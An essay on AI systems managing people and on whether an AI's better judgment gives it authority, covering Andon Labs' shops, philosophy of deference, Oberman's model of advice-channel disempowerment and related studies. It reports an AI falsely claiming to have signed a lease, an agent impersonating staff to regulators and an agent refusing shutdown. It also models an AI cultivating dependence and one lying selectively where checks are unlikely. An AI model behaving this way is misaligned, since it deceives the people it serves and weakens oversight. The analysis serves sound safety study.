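Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, has human staff and an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the goods, prices and opening hours, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. It watches the shop through security cameras and sends the staff instructions on Slack.

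People did what Luna could not. Andon Labs helped with the permits, and a person had to sign the lease, although Luna claimed to have signed it. SFist (2026) reported that Luna also failed to schedule any staff for the opening.

Luna was a very lenient boss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes the first four months. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Employees came in late 27 times, and each time it replied with some version of "no worries". It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel and messaged staff late at night. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

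Her colleague Felix Carson says he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Carson still called Luna a "decent manager", but said it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside an AI with a checklist.

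The shop is losing money. Entrepreneur reported a loss of $62,000 after four months, while SFGate reported in September that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. The two figures conflict unless they count different costs.

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had become, as far as it knew, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs asked Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. After a staff member told it that there had already been warnings and prompted it further, Luna recommended dismissal. Staff at Andon Labs then reviewed the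 recommendation and carried it out.

Luna hardly decided on the dismissal itself, since someone with power over it raised the subject, supplied the missing facts and kept asking after it had given a milder answer. A human manager whose employer did the same would probably see that the employer wanted a dismissal and carry it out. Andon Labs conceded in its announcement, which The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes, that it had needed to remind Luna to act, but it still called the dismissal Luna's decision. The company also has a commercial interest in the story, because in September it began offering other businesses the platform it uses to run its own.

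Andon Labs can overrule Luna at any time. It formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and Petersson said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

The company also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages human baristas. In its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

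The eggs did little harm because the baristas knew not to put them in the oven. Some of Mona's emails were more worrying. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona impersonated two employees in messages to city regulators in the first two weeks. Staff can refuse to carry out a mistaken instruction, but they can't stop an email they haven't seen, so they will have fewer chances to catch mistakes as agents take over more of a business's correspondence.

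Another of the company's agents, Vendo, refused to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. Lichtenberg reports that this happened when Fortune's journalists were trying to break the agent before a conference. The refusal is less alarming than it sounds because the request came from one of the agent's users. A good shop assistant would also refuse if a customer told him to close the shop. The episode would matter much more if Andon Labs had given the order.

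### Where the goals came from

None of these systems appears to have set its own ultimate goal. Uber wanted trips, and Andon Labs wanted a profitable shop. Luna came closest, because its instruction to make a profit left many decisions open. According to Blooloop, Andon Labs let Luna "do whatever it wanted with" the space, and Luna decided to sell books and candles. These choices determined what the staff did each day, but Luna made them to meet a goal people had given it, as a human shop manager would.

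Luna may have been lenient because it tended to go along with whoever was talking to it. Claudius seems to have done the same when it gave in to customers, and Luna gave up its milder recommendation when Andon Labs pressed it. If that explanation is right, Luna's staff could steer their manager by asking for things. The leniency could also be a sign that Luna put its employees' happiness above profit. Petersson found it promising that the AI gave priority to their well-being, though he thinks the experiment shows that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

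Drivers and warehouse workers have taken tasks from software for years, and Rivera and Carson mostly follow Luna's instructions. But they know that Andon Labs will pay them regardless of how Luna evaluates them, so they can ignore a foolish instruction without risking their pay. Ride-hailing drivers often can't, because the software that gives them instructions also controls their income.

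## Does better judgment give an AI a claim to be followed?

Luna's staff could ignore its sillier instructions because they usually knew better. A superintelligence would by definition know better than the people it advised. This seems to give them a reason to defer to it, which means following its judgment in place of their own. For a doctor who reads scans, the argument would go like this:

1. The AI judges scans better than she does.
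2. She can know that it does.
3. She will be right more often if she follows it than if she mixes in her own view.
4. So she should follow it.

The claim about mixing looks doubtful, because a second opinion usually helps. But a much less accurate second opinion does harm if it is allowed to decide cases. Suppose that each scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, that the AI is right about 99% of scans and the doctor about 80%, and that their errors are independent. She is then no likelier to be wrong about a scan the AI misreads than about any other. Out of 1,000 scans, the expected results are:

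| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 792 | 198 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 206 of the 1,000 scans, and the doctor is right on 8 of those (roughly 4%). If she always follows the AI, she gets 990 scans right. If she overrules it in one disagreement out of ten, without being able to tell which ones it got wrong, she gets about 971 right.

Overruling the AI makes her more likely to be right only when she knows something unusual about the case. Before she considers that evidence, the odds are about 25 to 1 against her, so it must be at least 25 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Another patient's name on the scan might be enough. A strong impression that the shadow is harmless probably isn't, because she has had strong impressions about many of the scans she got wrong.

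The assumption of independence matters much less than the AI's accuracy. Even if the doctor were right about every scan the AI misread, she would be right in only 10 of 210 disagreements, or just under 5%. But if the AI's accuracy falls to 70% at a hospital with a different scanner while the doctor's stays at 80%, she is right in 63% of their disagreements, and following the AI makes her less accurate.

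### What the numbers assume

To get the 99% figure, someone must have checked the AI's answers against independent evidence, such as biopsies, on scans like the ones the doctor is now reading. Where nobody can check the answers, there is no such figure to put into the calculation.

The AI and the doctor must also share an aim. If an AI were right 99% of the time about which treatment earns the clinic the most money, its accuracy would give the doctor no reason to prescribe that treatment.

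The calculation also treats the AI's errors as accidents. An AI trying to deceive the doctor could tell the truth about 990 scans and lie about the ten that mattered most to its goals. Its record would look the same as that of an honest system that made ten mistakes, but she would be following it in the cases where she most needed not to. It might achieve an even better record by working out which scans people would check and telling the truth about those.

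### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of how better judgment could support authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued in 1970 that nobody could be. He thought every rational person has a duty to act on her own moral assessment, and that she breaks this duty if she does something merely because an authority told her to.

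Raz answered that people who insist on their own judgment can act worse as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his view, the service conception. Under its normal justification thesis, someone has authority over a person if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz added that an authority should base its directives on those same reasons.

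Raz also held that such directives are pre-emptive reasons, which replace a person's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. If a warehouse manager tells a worker to move a pallet, the worker should not then consider whether another job would be more efficient, because the manager has already done that. But the instruction replaces only the considerations within the manager's authority, so if moving the pallet is dangerous, the worker can still take that into account.

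Authority of this kind varies by person and subject. An AI could have it over a junior doctor but not a specialist, and for reading scans but not for setting staff rosters. Raz also recognized that some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. The encyclopedia's example is a team of government psychologists who could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose. An AI could probably do this too, but he would still have good reason to choose his own friends.

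Raz thought that people must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes him as writing that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Otherwise people would follow the right authority only by luck. But Kirby argues that Raz was inconsistent, because elsewhere he seemed to allow authority over people who do not believe in it. If authority must be knowable, a superintelligence that is wiser than everyone but cannot show it has no authority. Without that requirement, people could have a duty to obey an AI that they have every reason to distrust, which is hard to accept.

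The philosopher Stephen Darwall, who criticized Raz again in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), doubted that a person gains authority over others just because they would do better by following him. A client may well make more money by doing whatever her financial adviser says, but he cannot demand that she comply, and she does not have to answer to him if she buys the wrong shares. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without anyone having a right to demand it. With this reply he saves the normal justification thesis but gives up much of what people usually mean by authority. If people had only this kind of duty to follow an AI, it would have no grounds for complaint if they ignored it.

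The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives another counterexample, in which the Nazis ask an opponent, George, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. He slows production most by doing the job as they direct, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Raz's requirement that directives rest on the subject's own reasons might exclude the case, since the Nazis don't share George's reasons. Either way, a person can do better by following someone whose aims he rejects, so good results from following an AI do not show that it shares its users' aims.

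### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. As Anne Baril explains in a review of *Epistemic Authority* (2012), on Zagzebski's view an authority's belief is a reason that replaces people's other reasons for believing the same thing. Zagzebski thinks people should accept the authority's belief when they conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely than their own efforts to give them beliefs that survive later reflection. She counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so an AI could presumably be one whether or not it has beliefs.

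People don't usually average a thermometer's reading with their own guess at the temperature. But someone who is shivering when the thermometer reads 40°C should suspect the thermometer, and she can't do that if she has discarded her other reasons for judging the temperature. Christoph Jäger objected in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that Zagzebski's view also gives problematic results when a person and an authority agree.

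The doctor's scans support both complaints. The AI is wrong about once in 400 scans when she agrees with it, and about once in 26 when she disagrees. If she replaced her own reasons with the AI's verdict, she would put the risk at one in 100 in both cases. So pre-emption gives her the more reliable answer but the wrong level of confidence in it. A one-in-26 risk might well justify a biopsy before an operation. To spot that higher risk, she has to form her own opinion before seeing the AI's, even though she will almost never follow hers over the AI's.

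*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies this dispute to AI and rejects pre-emption. Lange objects, among other things, that an AI's success leads people to assume it has already considered whatever they know, and that it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. It may also give no reasons, so a doctor who abandons her own is left with a verdict she doesn't understand. Some current systems give reasons, but users still need a way to tell whether those reasons explain the answer.

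Lange's alternative treats the AI's output as one reason among others, though a weighty one. A user should defer to a system with an established advantage unless:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

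Outside Lange's exceptions, the user simply defers, so his doctor would usually act much like Zagzebski's. The exceptions are sensible for a scanner with no access to what the patient said in the waiting room. They protect less against a superintelligence, because a user would rarely have grounds to think it had missed something. Lange suggests that the user could give the AI her reason and ask for a new assessment, which works if the AI is honest.

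Lange also argues that his view would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for exceptions. This benefit depends on whether experts do stay alert when an AI advises them. He thinks few current systems meet his standard, and that narrow medical imaging systems come closest when they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

### From being right to being in charge

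A person may have excellent reasons to follow an AI without the AI having any right to make her do so. The philosopher David Estlund made the same point about economists in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that economists' greater knowledge does not justify giving them more political power. He replied to anyone who infers a right to rule from knowing best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He called this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

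In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund argued that a doctor's right to make decisions about a patient's body comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs another basis. Estlund thought expertise could supply it only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, it would not follow that they may coerce atheists, who can reasonably doubt that Catholics have this expertise.

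Caplan was unpersuaded, writing in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. But Estlund's case for democracy rests on more than numbers. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could toss a coin instead of holding an election. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because reasonable people can see that trials tend to get things right.

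An AI might pass Estlund's test for some political questions. If it had published thousands of forecasts about the effects of taxes, and most had come true, people with very different views could accept that it was good at forecasting. They would have no such record for judging its opinion on how much inequality to accept in return for growth.

Another argument for rule by an AI is that people tacitly consent to the decisions of AI services by using them every day. But using an AI would not amount to consenting to its rule if people had no alternative left. The philosopher David Hume answered a similar argument about governments in the eighteenth century. He imagined a man who was carried aboard a ship against his will and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard.

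Some philosophers hold that a state may rule without consent if its rule is necessary for morally urgent ends, such as basic security and justice. This is a more promising basis for an AI's authority, since there might be cases where only an AI could prevent a nuclear war. A. John Simmons objects that a state which annexed its neighbour's land and then governed it well would still seem to have no right to rule there. His opponents answer that people may be reacting only to the violence and injustice that annexation usually involves. But an AI would also have to show that its rule was necessary, and it could usually advise a human government instead.

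John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extended Estlund's worry to decisions that governments make by algorithm. These decisions may be better than those officials would have made, but people may be unable to understand how the algorithm reached them, and so unable to take much part in them. Danaher considered resisting the algorithms and accommodating them, for instance by enhancing people's abilities. He thought neither was likely to succeed without endangering other things people value. Whether people could check an AI whose reasons they can't understand is partly a technical question, but Danaher's worry remains even if the AI's decisions are good.

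Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity alone does not make rule by algorithm illegitimate. Opaque government is wrong because it leads rulers to breach their duties to the public, and Volkov doubts that algorithms have such duties. But the officials who install an algorithm still have them. If a ministry refuses a woman's pension because of a score nobody can explain, it still owes her a reason.

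### Bostrom's sovereign and coherent extrapolated volition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be truer than people's on most topics, and that people should therefore defer to it whenever feasible. He applied this even to the choice of the AI's goals. Many people in earlier centuries saw nothing wrong with slavery, and people today may be making moral errors just as bad. If they wrote their present values into a superintelligence, they might make those errors permanent. Bostrom thought it better to give the AI a method for finding out what is worth pursuing.

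Bostrom also worried that a more obedient system, such as an oracle or a genie, could give its operators enormous power, which they might use badly. A sovereign that pursued the good of everyone would not have to take orders from its operators. This is a serious point in its favour, though Bostrom did not conclude that a sovereign was the safest choice.

Somebody still has to build the sovereign and decide what it will pursue. The builders have much the same power as a genie's operators, but they use it only once, at the start. They may be unable to correct a mistake. Estlund's question also applies to them, because they would be choosing a ruler for everyone else. At most, Bostrom's argument shows that a sovereign could be less dangerous than a genie controlled by the wrong people.

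The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one possible goal for such a system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that follows his volition rather than his instruction gives him box B instead of the empty box he asked for. For humanity as a whole, the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

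The proposal offers an answer to Estlund, since the AI would be carrying out what people themselves would want if they knew more, rather than ruling in the name of its own wisdom. But it would be acting against what some of them actually want, and the further it extrapolates, the less the result looks like their own wish. The man with the box will agree as soon as he looks inside, but a devout woman might be told that she would have lost her faith if she had known more, and she has no similar way to check.

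The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about this kind of reasoning in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). A ruler who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore their actual wishes, and even oppress them, while claiming to set them free. An AI might be more sincere than the rulers Berlin had in mind, but people would have the same difficulty contradicting it.

People's wishes may also fail to converge, however much they learn. The AI's answer could depend on whose wishes count, and on whether it models people as learning more before or after they become kinder. Yudkowsky himself later recommended giving the first advanced AI systems limited tasks, and treated coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for when people can align an AI reliably.

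### Medicine, morals and politics

The argument for deference is strongest in medical diagnosis, because a biopsy or the course of the disease can show who was right. Even there, it fails when the doctor cannot know that the AI is better, for example because the AI's record comes from a different group of patients. The argument is weaker for choosing a treatment. With an operation, a singer may live two years longer but lose her voice. The AI can estimate both effects better than she can, but what her voice is worth depends on her, and she is entitled to refuse the operation even if the AI correctly predicts that she will regret refusing.

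On moral questions, the first difficulty is knowing that the AI judges better, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check it against. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe proposals for moral advisers that avoid this problem by starting from the user's own stated values and working out what they imply. A user could test such an adviser by asking whether she still agreed with its advice a month later, but an adviser that was merely persuasive would also pass. Erler and Müller note that a company could build an adviser to nudge users towards the company's interests, and suggest certification and a detailed justification for every recommendation.

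Even if a moral adviser had a perfect record, people might have reason not to follow it on everything. Baril suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs, and understanding the reasons for them, may be part of living well. Her point applies most strongly to the beliefs a person lives by. But a manager who knows he is unfair to one of his staff could sensibly let an AI decide on her request for leave. Erler and Müller also describe a proposal that avoids the problem by having the AI ask questions, as Socrates did, so that the user thinks harder and has no verdict to defer to.

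Even if the argument succeeded for every citizen separately, it might not give the AI a right to coerce those who refuse to follow it. A legislature could give an AI some legal authority, but that authority would come from the legislature, which could take it back. Raz thought that political authorities earn their legitimacy largely by coordinating people, and an AI could do that. If one system directs all of a city's traffic, a driver has a reason to obey it even when he knows a quicker route, because everyone else is relying on him to do so. But he has the same reason to stop at a red light, so this reason to obey doesn't depend on the system having better judgment than he does.

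## How reliance on advice becomes loss of control

Some AI safety researchers have proposed "boxing" a powerful AI, which means cutting it off from everything except a channel for answering questions. Bostrom's oracle is one example. Boxing is meant to keep the AI from taking control, since it can't spend money or open a door, and anyone who dislikes its advice can ignore it. But researchers have worried from the start that a persuasive oracle could act through whoever read its answers.

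People are free to ignore any single piece of advice, but someone who uses an AI every day may get thousands of pieces. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a person who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking its routes. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the way by herself. She may have been right to trust it every time, since it knew the roads better than she did. But she has also lost the habit of overruling it, without ever deciding to.

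### Oberman's model

The central quantity in the model is ε (epsilon), the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, she does what the AI recommends one time in five and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The share changes from one round of conversation to the next:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here δ (delta) is the fraction of her reliance that fades each round, and η (eta) is how strongly the AI's message builds new reliance. A flattering message has a high η. The formula multiplies η by 1 − ε(t) because a message can add reliance only where her behaviour doesn't follow the advice yet. For example, with ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, her old reliance fades to 0.19 and the message adds 0.08, so ε rises to 0.27. If the AI kept sending such messages, ε would settle at η/(η + δ), which is two-thirds.

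In each round the AI can either answer with the most helpful reply, which builds no reliance, or cultivate reliance with a slightly less useful one. The AI's only reward is the user's approval, and cultivating immediately lowers that approval by c. The AI gains approval later because, Oberman assumes, people who rely on an AI second-guess it less and so rate the same answer higher. In any round, reliance adds αε to the approval the AI gets.

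Whether this trade is worth making depends on the AI's patience, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Approval in the next round is worth γ times as much to the AI as approval now, approval in the round after that is worth γ² times as much, and so on. Patience depends mostly on how people use the AI. It is high for an assistant that remembers its users for years and low for one that starts afresh with every question.

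Suppose the AI cultivates once, when ε is 0. In the next round her reliance is higher by η, which brings αη of extra approval, worth γαη today. A round later some of that reliance has faded, and the extra approval is worth γ²αη(1 − δ). Adding up all the later rounds gives

γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

Cultivating pays if this is more than c. Setting the two equal and solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

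An AI with less patience than γ* always does best by answering. If it has more, it does best by cultivating her reliance, at least for a while, even if it has no desire for power. Each cultivating message gains less than the one before, because less of her behaviour remains to be influenced. The AI stops when the gain falls below c. If reliance doesn't fade, this happens when ε reaches 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ).

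### A worked example

Oberman's example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. Each cultivating message therefore converts 1% of the behaviour that doesn't yet follow the AI's advice, and reliance never fades. The threshold γ* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91, so an AI with γ = 0.95 cultivates reliance. It stops after 64 rounds, when ε reaches about 0.47, and then gives only helpful answers, but nearly half of what the person does still follows its advice. With γ = 0.99, the AI would continue until ε was about 0.90.

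The result changes if conversations end after a fixed number of rounds and her reliance then returns to zero. In a conversation of 15 rounds, the AI loses 0.1 by sending a cultivating message in the first round and gains only about 0.097 from it over the remaining 14, so it never cultivates. With 16 rounds the gain is about 0.102, which is enough for the AI to cultivate.

The jump is small, because the AI's best plan in a 16-round session contains only one cultivating message, which raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Fifteen rounds is not a safe length in general. If cultivating messages were ten times as effective (η = 0.1), the AI would benefit from sending them in sessions of just three rounds. But if η stayed at 0.01 and reliance faded by 5% a round, γ* would be about 0.952, so the AI with γ = 0.95 would never send them. Oberman's values are illustrative and don't describe any real assistant.

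Her loss depends on what the AI recommends. In the example, she would choose a hard task she values at 1, and the AI recommends an easy one she values at 0. When ε is 0.47, she can count on only 0.53 a round. If the AI recommended the hard task instead, she would lose nothing in practice. Oberman would still say she had lost power, because she couldn't resist if the AI began to recommend something else. "Kindness does not restore the guarantee," he writes. Like Pettit, whom he cites, he measures people's power by what they could secure even if the other party turned against them.

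### Caps and resets

Oberman proves that a pre-launch test of how often people follow an assistant's recommendations can't put a limit on the eventual loss unless it takes account of how long people will use the assistant. A company might find that people ignore most of the recommendations and conclude that the assistant is safe, but later messages change how often people follow its advice. Checking each message separately for unwanted effects on the user's behaviour can also miss the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the user was going to do anyway.

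He then considers two safeguards that do help. One is a cap on ε that the conversation can't change. For example, a hospital could keep ε from exceeding 0.4 by choosing 60% of scans at random and hiding the AI's verdict on them from its doctors. With a cap, the outcome a person can guarantee may still fall below what she could achieve alone, but only by a limited amount. The shortfall is at most the cap divided by 1 − γ, as a share of the most she could possibly get.

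This bound is weak because one bad decision can spoil everything after it. With γ = 0.95, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 20 times the cap, so it rules nothing out unless the cap is below 5%. Where decisions don't affect later ones, as in the two-task example, the shortfall is no greater than the cap. A cap also leaves the AI with a reason to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

A reset returns ε to a starting level at fixed intervals, for example by wiping the AI's memory of the user. If the sessions are short enough, this removes the AI's reason to cultivate reliance, since it doesn't have time to gain back what it gives up in doing so. A reset doesn't limit how much reliance could build up within a session, and a user who already trusts the AI starts each session with a high ε. That seems a serious problem in practice, because wiping an assistant's memory leaves the user's memory intact.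 Someone who has taken its advice every morning for a year will probably take it tomorrow, even if the assistant no longer has any record of them.

Neither caps nor resets undo what people have already done on an AI's advice. Suppose a cap holds ε at 0.01, and an AI recommends in every round that a man sell his shop, which he could never buy back. After 100 rounds, there is about a 63% chance that he has sold it. Caps and resets don't restore lost skills either, so the driver who has forgotten how to find her way home would still need directions. A cap also limits good advice as much as bad, and a reset discards things about the user that are worth remembering.

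A cap also depends on the officials who set and enforce it. If they consult AI systems about where to set it, the cap is subject to the same influence it is meant to restrict. Oberman accepts this and claims his guarantee only for one person's relationship with one adviser.

### What the model assumes

Oberman's theorem concerns an AI that seeks approval, plans across its whole relationship with users, and has users who approve of it more as they rely on it more. It doesn't prove his more general conclusion, "The dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." If reliance doesn't raise approval, α is 0 and the AI never gains by cultivating reliance. If a developer trains an AI only on users' ratings of single replies, the AI has no reason to sacrifice approval now for approval next month.

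Such an AI could still build reliance if users liked cultivating replies as much as helpful ones. Oberman assumes that they like them slightly less, so c is positive. If c were zero, γ* would also be 0, and even an AI that gave very little weight to future rewards would cultivate reliance. The result therefore depends a good deal on how users rate the replies that make them dependent, which researchers can measure.

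The person in the model either follows the AI's recommendation or does what she already had in mind, and never uses the advice to make a new plan. A real driver who hears "turn left" might guess there is a traffic jam ahead and take a third route. Oberman shows in a supplement that someone who can revise her plans this way keeps at least as much power as the person in the model, so his figures may overstate her loss. This ability stops helping her only when ε reaches 1, because then none of her own plans takes effect.

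A single number for reliance is also crude, because the same person may follow an AI's recipes exactly and never ask it about her marriage.

### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude. An automated tool rated the conversations and summarized patterns without showing the researchers users' data. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which the AI made moral judgments for them or took over decisions that should have reflected their own values.

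Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people asked about relationships or health. In some conversations, users asked Claude what to say in romantic messages, and over 50 to 100 exchanges or more it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users seem to have sent the messages more or less as written. Some users who sent messages the AI had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of this may have been role play, but they also deferred to the AI on money and physical safety.

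Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. If replies that build reliance are popular in the same way, c is zero or negative, and an AI can learn to give them without valuing future rewards. But a conversation that could mislead a user doesn't necessarily make her more reliant. People who already like the AI may also defer to it more and rate it more highly.

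Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but note that the kinds of users who leave ratings may have changed. For privacy reasons they could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't track the growth in one person's reliance that Oberman's equation describes.

The two papers also disagree about what counts as a loss. Sharma and colleagues don't consider people disempowered because they can no longer navigate by the stars, since GPS gets them where they want to go. By that standard, Oberman's driver has probably lost nothing yet. Oberman would count the driver's lost sense of direction, since it leaves her with less to fall back on if she starts getting bad directions.

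*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring experiment. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to flatter users and agree with them. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to another person. They said which way they were leaning before each choice. Some then decided alone, some talked to a chatbot first, and some talked to one that had been instructed to be more sycophantic.

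Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. This is probably because a sycophantic chatbot still mentions things the user hasn't thought of. Most of the 249 researchers asked for predictions had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it made participants somewhat more accurate. A more sycophantic version brought people's choices together less, but it didn't drive them apart compared with having no chatbot.

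Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which fits Oberman's assumption that c is positive. This is in some tension with the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied. The topic may explain the difference, since someone who has just quarrelled with her partner may want reassurance more than someone dividing money between two investments.

The experiment is less reassuring about influence itself, because people with opposite leanings ended up closer together when the chatbot changed some of their minds, though often for the better. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least once a week. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as evidence that frequent users aren't especially vulnerable to sycophancy. It would also fit Oberman's account, in which people follow an AI more as they use it more. But people who were already more willing to take an AI's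 advice may have become frequent users for that reason.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them enough, can make good judges worse. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is plausible because the best readers had the most accuracy to lose by letting a weaker system influence them.

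People may also fail to notice that something has influenced them. The same article describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. The experiment didn't involve AI, but if people using AI are similar, asking them how much they rely on it would be a poor way to measure ε.

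In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a study of experts' judgments about research, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic secretly assigned participants' AI agents an option to favour. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). *Handoff* cites the study as a reason to doubt that human approval inside AI companies is always a real check.

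The figure is less alarming if people would often have chosen the same option without an agent. With two options that looked equally good, they would have done so about half the time. It is also less alarming if the favoured option could not have been much worse than the alternative, because following a biased adviser would then do little harm. But if people do follow an agent this often from the start, the agent has little need to cultivate their reliance.

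An AI may be able to change what people do without recommending anything, if they believe it can predict their choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could give up a guaranteed reward and take only a box with unknown contents. The researchers told some participants that an AI had determined what was in the box by predicting their choice, and told others that a random wheel had determined it. The possible payoffs were the same for both groups. Between 42% and 45% of those told about the AI gave up the guaranteed reward, a substantially higher share than among those told about the wheel.

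### Resistance to AI advice

People also resist advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* contains some evidence of it. In a further set of scenarios, participants made the equivalent choice in 11% of cases when nobody had predicted what they would do. The figure rose to 27% when they heard that an AI had predicted that choice, and to 37% when they heard that a human expert had. Some participants considered human experts a more acceptable source of predictions. Participants discounted the AI's prediction, but it still had more than half the effect of the expert's.

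People seem to resist an AI more when it would act for them than when it would only advise them. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The researchers used a questionnaire about each participant's values to vary whether an adviser shared those values, recommended what they favoured, or did both.

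Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They chose it 40% of the time, which suggests that many people wanted more than agreement. Park and colleagues then asked participants which advisers, if any, they would use for new tasks. In 12% of cases they wouldn't consult any, and in 38% they wouldn't let any act on their behalf. These tasks were hypothetical, and people may be less careful when an AI offers to deal with a tedious email. But even if the reluctance is real, it protects people least from an AI that only gives advice, which is all Oberman's AI needs to do.

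In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people's resistance to AI influence can weaken when a group contains many AI agents. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired players described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a similarity score. People at first avoided adopting phrases from partners they took to be AI, but they adopted the agents' phrases as these became the group's usual ones. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions. When they made up three-quarters, they contributed all the main ideas. Groups led by people compared the shape to things like a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares.

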